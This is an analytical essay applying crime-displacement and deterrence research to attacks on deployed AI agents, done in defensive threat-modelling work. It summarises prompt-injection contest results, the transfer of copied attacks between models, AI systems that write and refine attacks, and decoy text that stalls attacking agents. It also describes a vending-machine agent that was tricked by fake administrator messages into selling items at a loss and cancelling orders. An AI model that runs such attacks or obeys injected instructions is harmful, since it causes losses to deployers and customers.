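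Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026) reports a larger test of nine other techniques, covering seven models and 773 runs. Most of the techniques wasted the agent's time or drew it away from real targets. Agents reached at least one goal in 70 of 71 runs with ordinary decoys, but in 13 of 70 with all nine techniques added. For the six models with complete cost records, average spending per goal rose from $1.33 to $31.10.

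The protection varied greatly between models. Four of the seven never reached a goal against the combined decoys, but OpenAI's Astra succeeded in eight of its ten runs, though its average run took 81 minutes instead of nine. Tracebit has found that more capable models are harder to deceive. It also expects developers to include its research in future training data, which could help models recognise the decoys. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes an earlier system that worked more than 95% of the time, but against models that are long out of date.

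These decoys wouldn't stop a person working by hand. Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, points out that decoys meant to trigger safety restrictions work only on models with such restrictions, and expects more attackers to run unrestricted models on their own computers. As of July, Tracebit hadn't tested unrestricted models. False leads might still slow these models down, because they don't depend on the model refusing anything. An attacker who notices that an agent keeps stopping could also filter out the text that causes it.

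A deployer's own agents might also read the decoy and stop working. Tracebit suggests choosing text that affects other developers' models, and notes that an agent doing a specific job is less likely than an intruder to read every stored password. If someone has hijacked the deployer's agent, however, the deployer may want it to stop.

Interrupting an AI agent might deter the person running it, if failed runs become expensive or an alarm leads defenders to that person. The agent itself isn't deterred in the strict sense, because it has no punishment to fear. In Tracebit's earlier series of 951 runs, telling agents that decoys might be present cut complete takeovers from 20% to 3%. Attackers have no reason to pass on that warning, so a defender would have to put it where the agent would read it, and the agent might not believe it.

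### Boasts, unclear rules and bug bounties

A company that advertises its agent as "impossible to trick" gives pranksters a reason to try. Nobody seems to have measured how many attacks such boasts cause, but there is some evidence that attackers respond to provocation. After Dutch police led the operation against Webstresser, attacks on targets in the Netherlands rose by 146% for about four weeks, which Collier and colleagues attribute to revenge. Seizing a criminal service is a much greater provocation than a slogan, but a deployer can remove the slogan, and any taunts the agent adds to its refusals, without harming honest users.

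Unclear rules let people tell themselves they are doing nothing wrong. Booters called their attacks "stress tests", and many customers believed them. Shoppers may have a better excuse, because asking for a discount is legitimate and the agent is there to answer. A shop could say that customers may ask for refunds and argue with the agent's decision, but may not invent orders or pretend to be staff. This rule would make it easier to justify closing an account, even if it deterred nobody.

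Detailed rules can give people ideas. Howell and colleagues cite a suggestion that signs warning about pickpockets may advertise the crime. Similarly, people could treat a list of forbidden phrases as a list of things to try. Stern wording might also discourage customers from disputing a wrong decision.

A bug bounty pays people who report security flaws. It gives curious people a lawful way to use a weakness they find in an agent, and the deployer can fix it before someone else exploits it. The deployer should specify which agents people may test and forbid them from touching real customers' data. Testing on a separate copy is safer, because bounty hunters' attacks on the live agent would look the same in the logs as real attacks. The deployer also has to pay staff to read the reports, many of which may be worthless.

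We do not know whether bounties reduce attacks on agents. Vu and colleagues describe a booter operator who advertised their services as a freelance programmer after the police seizures, which suggests that some offenders will consider a lawful alternative. But that operator had programming skills, while someone who copies a message from the internet to get a $20 refund probably has nothing new to report and so would not earn a bounty.

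## Whether blocked attackers go elsewhere

A shop that stops a refund fraudster may only send them to the next shop. Criminologists call it displacement when a blocked offender moves to another target, place, time, method or offence. If every blocked attack moved, security would change who the victims were without reducing their number. The opposite effect, diffusion of benefits, may have protected Hyundais and Kias that didn't have the upgrade.

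### Six kinds of displacement

| Kind | What changes | Example with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | The place | A forum deletes hidden instructions aimed at shopping agents, and their author posts them on another forum |
| Temporal | The time | A customer waits for the weekend, when no staff review refunds |
| Target | The victim | A fraudster gives up on one shop's agent and tries another shop's |
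| Tactical | The method | A project strips out hidden comments, so the attacker puts the instructions in visible text |
| Offence | The crime | Someone who can't get refunds from an agent asks it for other customers' addresses |
| Perpetrator | The offender | A skill library bans a publisher of malicious skills, and someone else starts publishing similar ones |

Diffusion can take most of the same forms. For example, if a large shop starts checking refund claims, customers may also stop making false claims at shops that don't check. They may overestimate how many shops have started checking, or decide that refund fraud is no longer worth the trouble. One measure can also cause both effects, if some people give up and others find a new method.

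### What 102 evaluations found

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. Many looked for more than one kind of displacement, which gave 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of them and diffusion of benefits in 27%. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down 572 of the observations by kind.

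| Kind | Times examined | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Tactical | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Temporal | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |

The 26% is the share of observations that showed signs of displacement, not the share of crime that moved. In the thirteen evaluations with enough data to compare the two amounts, when crime did move, the increase nearby tended to be smaller than the amount prevented, so the measures still reduced crime overall.

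These results are less reassuring for deployers than the near-tie suggests, because diffusion is about as common as displacement only when the spatial results are included. Without them, displacement appears in 84 of 300 observations (28%) and diffusion in 52 (17%). Distance hardly matters to someone attacking an agent, so target and tactical displacement are more relevant, but researchers examined both much less often. They may also have looked for these kinds mainly where they already suspected a problem, which would make displacement seem more common than it is.

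All the counts are rough. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers judged whether each piece of evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and many of the evaluations had designs too weak for the reviewers to be sure.

Whether a blocked offender moves to another target depends largely on motivation, familiarity with other targets and methods, and whether other opportunities are close by. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing thinks a casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket because the local one has improved its security. Career criminals and people who need money are more likely to keep looking. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars in the 1980s, 43% said they would look for another target if something stopped them. Some of the others took being stopped as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day.

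Opportunists have little persistence, so a blocked attacker is more likely to give up. But they also don't care much which agent they attack, which makes it easier to move to another. Whether they do depends on how much effort it takes to find another easy target.

### How researchers measure displacement, and how they miss it

The usual method compares crime before and after a measure in three places: the protected area, a buffer zone around it, and a control area that the measure shouldn't affect. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, introduced a standard score for this, the weighted displacement quotient:

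quotient = change in the buffer zone relative to the control area ÷ change in the protected area relative to the control area

Suppose burglaries fall by 40 in the protected area, rise by 10 in the buffer zone and stay level in the control area. The quotient is 10 ÷ −40, or −0.25, so displacement to the buffer zone cancelled a quarter of the reduction. A positive quotient means that burglary fell in both places, which suggests diffusion. A quotient below −1 means that displacement was larger than the reduction.

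This method misses anyone who goes beyond the buffer zone or switches to an offence that victims rarely report or that nobody was counting. Displaced crime is especially hard to detect when it spreads thinly. If 100 blocked attacks moved to 10,000 other deployers, each would see an average of 0.01 extra attacks, and none could tell that anything had changed.

Displacement into the control area causes a different error by raising crime in the places used for comparison, which makes the measure look more effective than it was. *Civilianized safety practitioners reduce crime and disorder*, an evaluation of street safety workers in San Francisco, checked for this by repeating the analysis without the intersections next to the ones where they worked.

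### Later reviews and the Bogotá experiment

Later reviews replaced simple counts with pooled estimates of how much crime changed. Johnson, Guerette and Bowers updated the review of situational measures in 2012 and again found diffusion about as likely as spatial displacement. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* reviewed 16 evaluations of police work in small areas and reached a similar conclusion. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* looked at larger areas, where offenders would have to travel further to escape a measure, and found that displacement was uncommon there too.

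Two reviews since 2020 have broadly agreed. *Problem‐oriented policing for reducing crime and disorder* (Hinkle, Weisburd and colleagues, 2020) pooled 34 studies of policing in which police analyse a local problem and design a response to it. Crime and disorder fell by about 34%. There was no significant displacement and some evidence that the benefits spread to nearby areas, though only eight studies had the data to test for either.

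CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, which covers research up to March 2021, found signs of displacement in 38 of the 69 studies that looked for it (55%) and diffusion in 30 of 33 (91%). It concludes that diffusion is more likely, but the two percentages come from different sets of studies, and researchers may be more likely to report on diffusion when they have seen it. In the only study that found target displacement, burglars turned from marked household property to businesses. Few studies have looked for target displacement, so there is little evidence of how common it is.

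A large experiment in Bogotá, Colombia, gave a much less favourable result. In *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, more municipal services, both or neither. Crime fell modestly on the treated streets but appeared to move to neighbouring ones, especially property crime. A 2019 version of the paper ruled out a total fall in crime of more than 2% to 3%, but found tentative signs that homicide and rape had fallen across the city. Blattman and colleagues suggest that people with a lasting motive, such as money, move more readily than people who act in anger.

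The experiment tested policing and services, not locks, so it doesn't overturn the evidence on target hardening. But it suggests that a refund fraudster is more likely to try elsewhere than a customer who abuses an agent in anger.

### Steering locks on new cars only

British carmakers agreed to fit steering locks to new models from 1970 and to all new cars from 1971. Mayhew, Clarke and Hough (1980), in *Steering Column Locks and Car Theft*, compared samples of cars stolen in London in 1969 and 1973. New cars fell from 20.9% of the thefts to 5.1%. But Webb (1994), in *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft*, reports that the risk to older cars nearly doubled, and vehicle thefts nationally were 42% higher in 1973 than in 1969. Theft may have been rising anyway, so displacement needn't explain all the extra thefts of older cars.

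West Germany required locks on new vehicles from 1961 and on existing ones by mid-1962, which left thieves with few unprotected cars. Vehicle thefts in 1963 were 20% lower than in 1960. Researchers used to think that car theft had fallen by 63%, but the earlier figures included motorcycles and the later ones didn't.

In London, only 37% of cars had steering locks by 1973, and thieves could recognise many of those without by their age. Mayhew and colleagues concluded that owners would get the full benefit only if every car got a lock at the same time. An agent supplier that fixes only new installations would repeat the British mistake of protecting new cars and leaving old ones exposed, particularly if strangers can see which version an agent is running.

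Webb found that as more British cars got locks, the rate of car theft levelled off in the 1980s, while the rate of theft from cars doubled. Some thieves may have switched from stealing cars to stealing from them, but car stereos had also become more tempting, and victims reported more of these thefts to the police.

### Visible and hidden car trackers

Lojack, the radio transmitter that Ford advertised in Mexico, was hidden, but thieves could recognise protected cars because only certain new models in four states had it.

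Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records of thefts in Mexico from 1999 to 2004. Thieves might have moved to cars elsewhere in the country, so he compared each group of cars with its own earlier trend instead of using those cars as a control group. Theft risk fell by 48% for cars with Lojack, or about 119 thefts a year. Thefts of the same models in states without Lojack rose by about 22 a year, so 18% of the thefts prevented had moved to those states. The rise was concentrated in states within 320 kilometres, where the risk to those models went up by 156%.

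Thieves didn't clearly turn to other models, which Gonzalez-Navarro attributes to demand for particular spare parts. However, his estimates for those models are very imprecise. He estimates 298 fewer thefts of other models a year in the Lojack states, with a standard error of 236. The spillover could therefore be much larger than the 22 displaced thefts, and it would probably be beneficial. The 18% is a good estimate of one kind of displacement, but it doesn't reliably indicate the total effect.

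American thieves couldn't tell which cars had Lojack. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt found that car theft fell sharply in central cities when Lojack was introduced, while other crimes hardly changed. NBER's summary of their work, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), reports that every three devices installed in central cities prevented about one theft a year.

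Thieves can avoid a visible precaution by choosing a car without it, but they can't tell which cars have a hidden one, so every car is a risk. However, buyers have little reason to pay for a hidden precaution. Ayres and Levitt calculated that owners of Lojack, a hidden tracking device, and their insurers received less than 10% of the total benefit. Too few people bought one because it didn't make their own car less likely to be stolen, and other owners shared in the general fall in theft.

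Partial protection can work well when thieves can't tell who is protected. After the first year, Mexican owners had to pay to keep the recovery service, and only 60% did. Thieves couldn't see who had paid, and the reduction in theft risk fell only from 51% to 44%.

### Would agents see displacement or diffusion?

No study seems to have measured displacement or diffusion between deployers of AI agents, so any answer has to come from how the attacks work.

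Blocking some attacks doesn't send more of them to other deployers, because they already reach those deployers too. Text planted on a web page reaches every agent that reads the page, and a program that scans the whole internet tries every open control panel. Displacement can happen only when an attacker has limited time or money that they would otherwise have spent on the deployer that blocked them. Examples include a fraudster who talks to refund agents one at a time and an intruder who breaks into systems by hand.

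For attackers like these, the next victim is usually easy to find, because an OpenClaw control panel looks much the same wherever it is. Automation makes searching even easier. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on decoy systems, describes ARTEX, an open-source set of AI agents for attacking websites. Its developers released it in July 2026, and criminals and spies were using it by late August. An intruder who used AI against FortiGate firewalls, which guard company networks, moved on to easier victims when blocked.

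The same method will often work on the next victim too. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) tested attacks on OpenClaw and three other agents. None of the four could stop an attacker from extracting another user's data or sending unauthorised messages.

When copies of an agent share a weakness, the supplier can also fix it in all of them at once. If a supplier blocks unauthorised messages in every copy, much as West Germany required steering locks on every car, attackers will have fewer easy alternatives.

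Uncertainty about which agents are protected could also produce diffusion, but only if attackers lose something when an attempt fails. In a hypothetical example, an attempt costs $1 and earns an average of $2 from an unprotected agent and nothing from a protected one. If 60% of agents are protected and attackers can't tell which, an attempt earns $0.80 on average, $0.20 less than it costs. An attacker who knows this will leave all the agents alone, including the unprotected 40%. If protected agents display a badge, attackers will skip them and make an average profit of $1 per attempt on the rest.

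If an attempt costs one cent, attackers who can't tell protected agents from unprotected ones will still make money until more than 99.5% of agents are protected. Failed attempts usually cost little, and attackers can also test an agent before putting in more work, which removes much of the uncertainty about whether it is protected.

Displacement therefore seems a greater danger for agents than for houses, at least when the attacker wants money and works by hand. Diffusion is more plausible where attackers lose something valuable when they fail, such as a customer account. Pranksters may move on to another agent that is just as amusing to trick, or they may lose interest.

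### One deployer's gain and everyone's

Guerette quotes a police officer who expected offenders to go elsewhere and said, "as long as it is outside of our jurisdiction, we don't care." A deployer can reasonably think the same way. A shop that loses $10,000 less a year because fraudsters have moved to a competitor is better off, but society gains nothing if the competitor loses the same amount, and is worse off if the new victim is a charity that can't absorb the loss.

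Even if some blocked attackers go elsewhere, a deployer still has reason to protect its agent, because it is responsible for its own customers and the crime research suggests that at least some attackers will give up. But counting every attack the deployer avoids as an attack prevented can hide the harm to whoever the attackers targeted next.

Deployers and society have different interests in publicity. A badge that names one shop's protections may help that shop by sending fraudsters to other shops. The European Crime Prevention Network's guide *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* recommends publicising a measure without listing all the protected places, so that offenders think it covers more than it does. A payment company could announce that it reviews refunds from some of the shops it serves, without naming them. Each shop would have less reason to pay for this than for a badge,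 just as car owners had little reason to buy a hidden tracker.

Organisations that serve many deployers have better incentives. Gonzalez-Navarro suggests giving responsibility for highly mobile crimes to higher levels of government, which have to care about both the place crime leaves and the place it moves to. Similarly, a supplier with 5,000 shops as customers gains nothing when a fraudster moves from one shop to another.

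Some measures may also keep attackers busy instead of driving them to other targets. The decoy system in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* diverts anyone it identifies as an attacker to an isolated copy of the website, even when their attack works. While attackers explore the copy, they aren't looking for another victim, though they may start once they realise the site is a decoy.

### A study that could measure it

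A before-and-after study would need records from many deployers, because a single shop can't see where the fraudsters it blocked went next. Suppose several suppliers of refund agents sort their customers into groups of similar shops, so that a fraudster blocked by one shop would probably try another in its group. Researchers record successful attacks for six months, then randomly choose half of the groups, protect two-thirds of the shops in each, and record attacks for another six months. The remaining groups are the controls, and every shop gets the protection when the study ends.

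These invented results show how to calculate the effect:

| Successful attacks in six months | Before | After | Expected without the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected shops | 600 | 240 | 660 |
| Unprotected shops in the same groups | 300 | 400 | 330 |
| Shops in the control groups | 500 | 550 | – |

Attacks on the control groups rose by 10%, so the researchers would have expected a 10% rise elsewhere too. The net effect is the sum of two differences:

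(660 − 240) + (330 − 400) = 420 − 70 = 350 attacks prevented

There would be 420 fewer attacks on the protected shops than expected, but one in six of those missing attacks would have moved to neighbouring shops. Fewer than 330 attacks on the neighbours would point to diffusion of benefits.

The researchers would also have to count attacks in the same way everywhere. Protected shops may detect more attempts simply because they have started looking, so each group should include some decoy agents with identical logging. To see whether the same people were moving elsewhere, suppliers could compare scrambled payment details and attack messages without sharing customers' names. The researchers should also count refund fraud by phone and email, since some fraudsters will change their method, though this can take time. After gates closed off the alleys behind some British houses, burglars eventually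 began to use front doors more, but burglary still fell substantially overall.

The study could also test publicity. In half of the treated groups, only the protected shops would display a notice. In the other half, every shop would display the same notice, stating truthfully that some shops in the scheme review refund claims. If the car research applies to agents, unprotected shops should do worse in the groups where only protected shops display a notice.

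Fraudsters who moved to the control groups would make the protection look better than it was, and those who moved to shops outside the study would not be counted. The researchers could partly check for the first problem by testing whether attacks rose most in the control groups that most resembled the treated ones. They might also need far more shops than they would estimate from the invented numbers, because one persistent person can make many attacks, as happened on GitHub.

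## Whether shared exploits and AI help erase the skill gap

Many defences stop amateurs but not experts, so a deployer who relies on them assumes that most attackers lack expert skills. One objection is that only the first attacker needs skill. Once an expert finds a working attack, others can copy it, as thieves copied the method in the Hyundai and Kia videos. Someone with nothing to copy can ask an AI to write an attack.

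### Script kiddies and hotel locks

The objection is older than AI agents. In *Click Here to Bring Down the Internet*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (1998) compared attacks on computers with physical sabotage. A doctor who wants to poison someone needs to know how, has to get close to the victim, and may leave evidence. An attacker on the internet can be far away and have "no skill, just a software package downloaded from a hacker web site". Schneier's example was Ehud Tenenbaum, an Israeli hacker who attacked Pentagon computers with a tool he had downloaded. The tool exploited an old flaw, and the Pentagon hadn't installed a free patch that had been available for years.

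Security specialists call people who work this way "script kiddies". Udell (2000), in *Bruce Schneier's Secrets and Lies*, a review of Schneier's book on computer security, points out that fixes can spread as attacks do, since only one capable defender needs to find a fix and share it. But in Tenenbaum's case, someone had already found and shared the fix, and it protected only the computers whose owners had installed it.

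*Class Breaks*, a 2017 post on the blog Schneier on Security, explains why copying an attack matters more for software than for houses. Someone who picks a mechanical lock has to start again at the next door. A design flaw in an electronic hotel lock might let an attacker make one card that opens every door, and anyone who gets the attacker's software can do the same. Schneier contrasts burglaries, which affect a few houses at a time, with floods, which affect a whole town at once.

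Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (July 2026) extends the argument to AI, arguing that it can give people the ability to break into a network without the skill. Schneier thinks this removes an important safeguard, because people who spend years learning a dangerous skill usually also absorb their profession's rules. He also argues that free models without safety restrictions are now as good as those from the leading companies, and that people will share them as they once shared script kiddies' tools. He accepts that AI still works better for skilled attackers.

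An anonymous reader of Schneier on Security replied that the number of script kiddies doesn't matter, because a defence that stops one of them will stop them all. That is true of a spending cap, which rejects the thousandth excessive payment as reliably as the first. It is less true of a language model that resists 99.8% of attempts, since more attempts will bring more successes.

### Copied attacks in the 2026 contest

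The largest test of copying comes from a contest that Gray Swan held in late 2025 with AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts to attack 13 models with indirect prompt injection, for a share of $40,000 in prizes. An attempt succeeded if the injected text made the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in its reply to the user. About 3.2% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

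The organisers then selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran each one again, unchanged, on every model that could handle it.

| Attacks that had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | At least 50% when repeated | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

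These results support the objection for most of the models. Contestants' own attempts succeeded no more than 8.5% of the time on any model, while texts that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded at least 44% of the time on every other model. A beginner who copied one of those texts could therefore have done at least five times as well as the average contestant. This comparison somewhat overstates the copier's advantage, because the contestants' figure includes rough drafts and the copier's includes only texts that had already worked.

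Attacks developed on weak models, however, rarely worked on strong ones. A deployer using the most resistant model therefore faced little risk from someone who had practised on an easier target, while a deployer using a weaker model was exposed to attacks developed for almost any other.

A few people supplied many of the attacks that others could have reused. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of nearly identical texts that worked in at least three scenarios. Four people each supplied one entire family, and nine people contributed to the fifth. The largest family, with 63 attacks, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Successful attacks on two models rose sharply at about the time contestants discovered widely reusable texts.

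But the five families contained only 117 attacks, fewer than one in 20 of those that succeeded. Copying a general idea also helped much less than copying the finished text. The organisers sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, and the best one worked 4.3% of the time, only slightly above the overall rate of 3.2%, so someone who had only read about it would probably have gained little.

Attacks were also reusable in other contests. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of attacks transferred between models in an earlier Gray Swan contest. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a contest in which AI agents attacked other agents. A substantial group of the 1,433 winning attacks had forms that could be reused in unrelated kinds of work.

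Copying attacks was easier in the contest than it would be against a real company. Contestants could see the agent's conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to cause, and developers had switched off their separate filters. Most of the copied attacks were also tested on the same task they were written for, whereas a criminal who copies an attack on one shop's agent may have to adapt it to another shop's tools. Contestants could also adapt a successful text from one model to the next, which may have made their attacks transfer better than attacks people develop independently.

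### Old attacks on newer models

All 13 models date from 2025. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the contest in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, as well as a three-week public bounty for attacks on agents in real products.

The old attacks have become much less effective against leading models. In the organisers' tests, copied attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the contest's attacks failed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI had kept these attacks out of training, so the model hadn't simply learned to recognise them. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contest's attacks now work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini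 models and some versions of Claude.

Someone with a collection of last year's attacks is therefore unlikely to have much success against these models. Much like the Pentagon in 1998, a deployer who keeps using an older model hasn't installed a better-protected version that already exists.

Criminals may also leave developers less time to respond. The contest's organisers published only 95 of the attacks, none of which had worked on a commercial model with private weights, and shared the more dangerous ones privately with developers and governments. Someone who sells a new attack on a criminal forum won't warn developers about it.

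### AI that writes new attacks

An unskilled attacker who can't copy a working attack might get an AI to write one. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the contest's scenarios without the human attacks and asked it to write attacks against GPT-5.1. With one attack per scenario and no chance to test it, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the contestants. When it could test drafts on the target and revise them, it did much better.

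OpenAI then trained GPT-Red, a version that specialises in attacks, by having it practise against models that were learning to resist. GPT-Red beat both the contestants and ordinary GPT-5.5 with the same tools. On ten separate data-theft tasks, ordinary GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy ones but stalled on the harder ones. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to find weaknesses in its own models, so ordinary GPT-5.5 is a better guide to the help an amateur might get, assuming the public version wouldn't refuse to write attacks.

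OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a real agent that ran a vending machine in its office and, like the agent in Project Vend, came from Andon Labs. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then sent the real agent messages that falsely appeared to come from an administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The shop's minimum price was $0.50, which hardly reduces the loss on a $100 item. A minimum based on what the shop paid for each item would have protected it much better.

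Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much an attack depends on the AI that writes it. In 100 simulated scenarios, 16 copies of a model, working in eight teams, tried to make a target agent take a specific action unrelated to the user's request. Each copy wrote a text, tested it on the target, received a score and tried again, up to 20 times. The copies could share notes and see one another's best results.

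In one experiment, the researchers gave the attackers a list of strategies that had worked before, with examples. This tests copying fairly directly, although the attackers were models, not people. The table shows how often they beat Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 tries.

| Attacking model | No list | Ready-made list | No list at first, but recorded its own successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9% | 27% | 39% |
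| Gemini 4 Argon | 65% | 66% | 95% |

The list tripled the weaker model's success rate, but the stronger model did far better even without one. Earlier successes helped both models more when they came from the same series of attacks, probably because those strategies suited the target better.

Knowing what experts have done therefore didn't erase the difference in capability. However, an amateur may only have to pay for a more capable AI, rather than study for years to gain an expert's skill. If an amateur can get a leading model to cooperate, a deployer can't infer much about the attack from the amateur's lack of skill.

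The same tests only partly support Schneier's claim that free models are as good as those from the leading companies. Free models were nearly as dangerous as the best attacker when the target was weak, but much less dangerous when it was strong. Three models that anyone can download, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, beat the older Gemini 3.6 Flash in 85% to 91% of scenarios within 150 tries, but beat Gemini 4 Argon in only 0% to 3%. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded against another copy of itself in 13% of scenarios, and in 34% when allowed 320 tries.

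Gemini 4 Argon successfully attacked each of the three in at least 95% of scenarios, so a deployer who chooses one to save money may give up most of the protection that training can provide.

These figures probably overstate the danger to a real deployment. The actions were harmless, and a model that would record a stranger's blood pressure might still refuse to send away a password. Google had also turned off the filters and other protections that normally surround its models. In a separate test with those protections on, a version of the method using GLM-5.3 succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. Prompt Siren, which anyone could download, succeeded in 2 of 80. Google's researchers chose it because they could find no other open-source tool of its kind whose results they could reproduce, so the tools available to an attacker who copies others' work may lag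 well behind those used in research.

### The FortiGate intrusions

AI can also help people break into ordinary computer systems. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking intruder got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries. The Amazon Web Services report *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes the intruder as one person or a small group with low to medium technical skill, probably seeking money. The intruder used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write software.

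The intruder used a simple method, searching the internet for exposed login pages and trying common passwords. This worked where owners didn't also require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. AWS found no sign that the intruder had exploited any flaw in the firewalls. The intruder still stole the complete database of employees' login details in several organisations, and also targeted backup servers, a common step before a ransomware attack.

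The AI wrote technically accurate commands, but the intruder struggled when a victim's system differed from the plan. The intruder's notes recorded repeated failures because the victim had patched the software or closed the connection the attack needed. In one case, the intruder gave an AI a victim's entire network layout and working passwords, and asked how to reach systems they couldn't get into. When an organisation was well defended, they generally moved on to an easier one.

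This is good evidence that someone with modest skills can use AI to run a large campaign. It doesn't show how much the AI contributed, because people were trying common passwords on exposed login pages long before language models existed. AWS thinks a campaign of this size would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team, but that is a judgement made without a comparison group. A controlled trial could measure the AI's contribution by having beginners attack the same test systems, with a randomly chosen half getting AI help.

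One case also can't show what AI-assisted intruders are usually like. AWS learned so much about this intruder because the intruder had left plans, tools and victims' data on a publicly accessible server. A more skilled intruder who used AI to get past patched systems would probably have hidden this material, so the cases that investigators can study in detail may involve the least competent intruders. The campaign also took place early in 2026, and an intruder using today's models might recover from some of the failures that stopped this one.

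An OpenClaw control panel with a weak password is the same kind of target as these firewalls. Keeping the panel off the public internet would have blocked this intruder's method, no matter how many attack plans the AI wrote.

### Which defences depend on attackers lacking skill

The gap between static and adaptive attacks shows how well a defence works while amateurs have only old attacks to copy, but not how well it works once they get a new attack from an expert or an AI that can revise attacks for them. The entries below combine the results above with what is known about how each defence works.

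| Defence | If an amateur has an expert's new attack | If an amateur has an AI that can revise attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that recognises known attacks | Fails until someone updates it | Usually fails after enough tries |
| Model trained to resist | Depends on which model the expert attacked | Depends on how capable each model is |
| Hiding the agent's reasoning | No effect on a finished attack | Makes the search harder |
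| Limiting tries | Little effect if the attack works first time | Works if the attacker can't practise elsewhere |
| Strong login on a private control panel | Works unless the attack exploits a flaw in the software | Same |
| Spending cap, approved recipients or read-only access | Still limits the damage | Still limits the damage |

Only some of these entries have experimental support. One is hiding the agent's reasoning, which Kurakin and colleagues tested with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker. Hiding the target's reasoning reduced the attack success rate from 39% to 27% when the target was another copy of the same model, and from 8% to zero when the target was Gemini 4 Argon.

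The defences in the first four rows depend at least partly on what attackers know or can work out. A deployer who relies on them needs to keep updating the model and filters, and should expect occasional failures when a new attack spreads. The defences in the last two rows depend much less on attackers' ignorance, although an expert who finds an action the deployer forgot to restrict can tell everyone else.

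Kurakin and colleagues also conclude that deployers shouldn't rely on the model's resistance alone, even though their own company had greatly improved it. Dziemian and colleagues recommend design patterns such as those of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues.

### How quickly someone must block a copied attack

Filters and training can still protect deployers from copied attacks if defenders block each new attack before many people have it. How much time defenders have depends on how quickly the attack spreads.

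In this invented example, an expert publishes an attack on a refund agent that many shops use. People make ten attempts on the first day, and the daily number doubles every day after that. Half the attempts succeed, and each success costs a shop $20, so the first day's losses are $100. Total losses after *T* days are:

$100 × (2^*T* − 1)

| Days before the supplier blocks the attack | Total attempts | Total losses |
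|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $100 |
| 3 | 70 | $700 |
| 7 | 1,270 | $12,700 |
| 14 | 163,830 | About $1.6 million |

If the expert had kept the attack secret and made ten attempts a day, the losses after 14 days would have been only $1,400. When others copy the attack, a supplier that wants to keep total losses below $10,000 has to block it within six days. If the number of attempts doubled every week instead of every day, the supplier would have nearly four weeks. Halving the refund cap to $10 would give the supplier only about one more day with daily doubling, or one more week with weekly doubling.

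Real attacks can't keep doubling for long, because they run out of interested people and vulnerable agents. Growth may also be much slower than in the example. The ARTEX attack software took at most about two months to go from public release to criminal use, but that is weak evidence of how quickly a short piece of text would spread. The templates planted across the web show that copying text takes almost no effort.

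Retraining a model is probably too slow to stop a fast-spreading attack. OpenAI reported in July 2026, more than six months after the contest, that GPT-5.6 resisted all the contest's attacks. Some models released in between may have resisted most of them, but even a few months would be far too long in the example. A filter can be quicker, because a supplier that runs the agent centrally could add a rule against the new text the same day. Copiers may then reword the text, and with an AI's help they may not need to know which words triggered the filter.

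Temporarily removing a permission works no matter how attackers word their text. If a supplier sees the same unusual refund across many shops, it could make every agent ask a person to approve refunds until the supplier understands the attack, although honest customers would have to wait for their refunds.

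## Whether threat models should centre on opportunists

Designing mainly against opportunists makes sense only if five things are true:

1. Most people who attack agents are unskilled.
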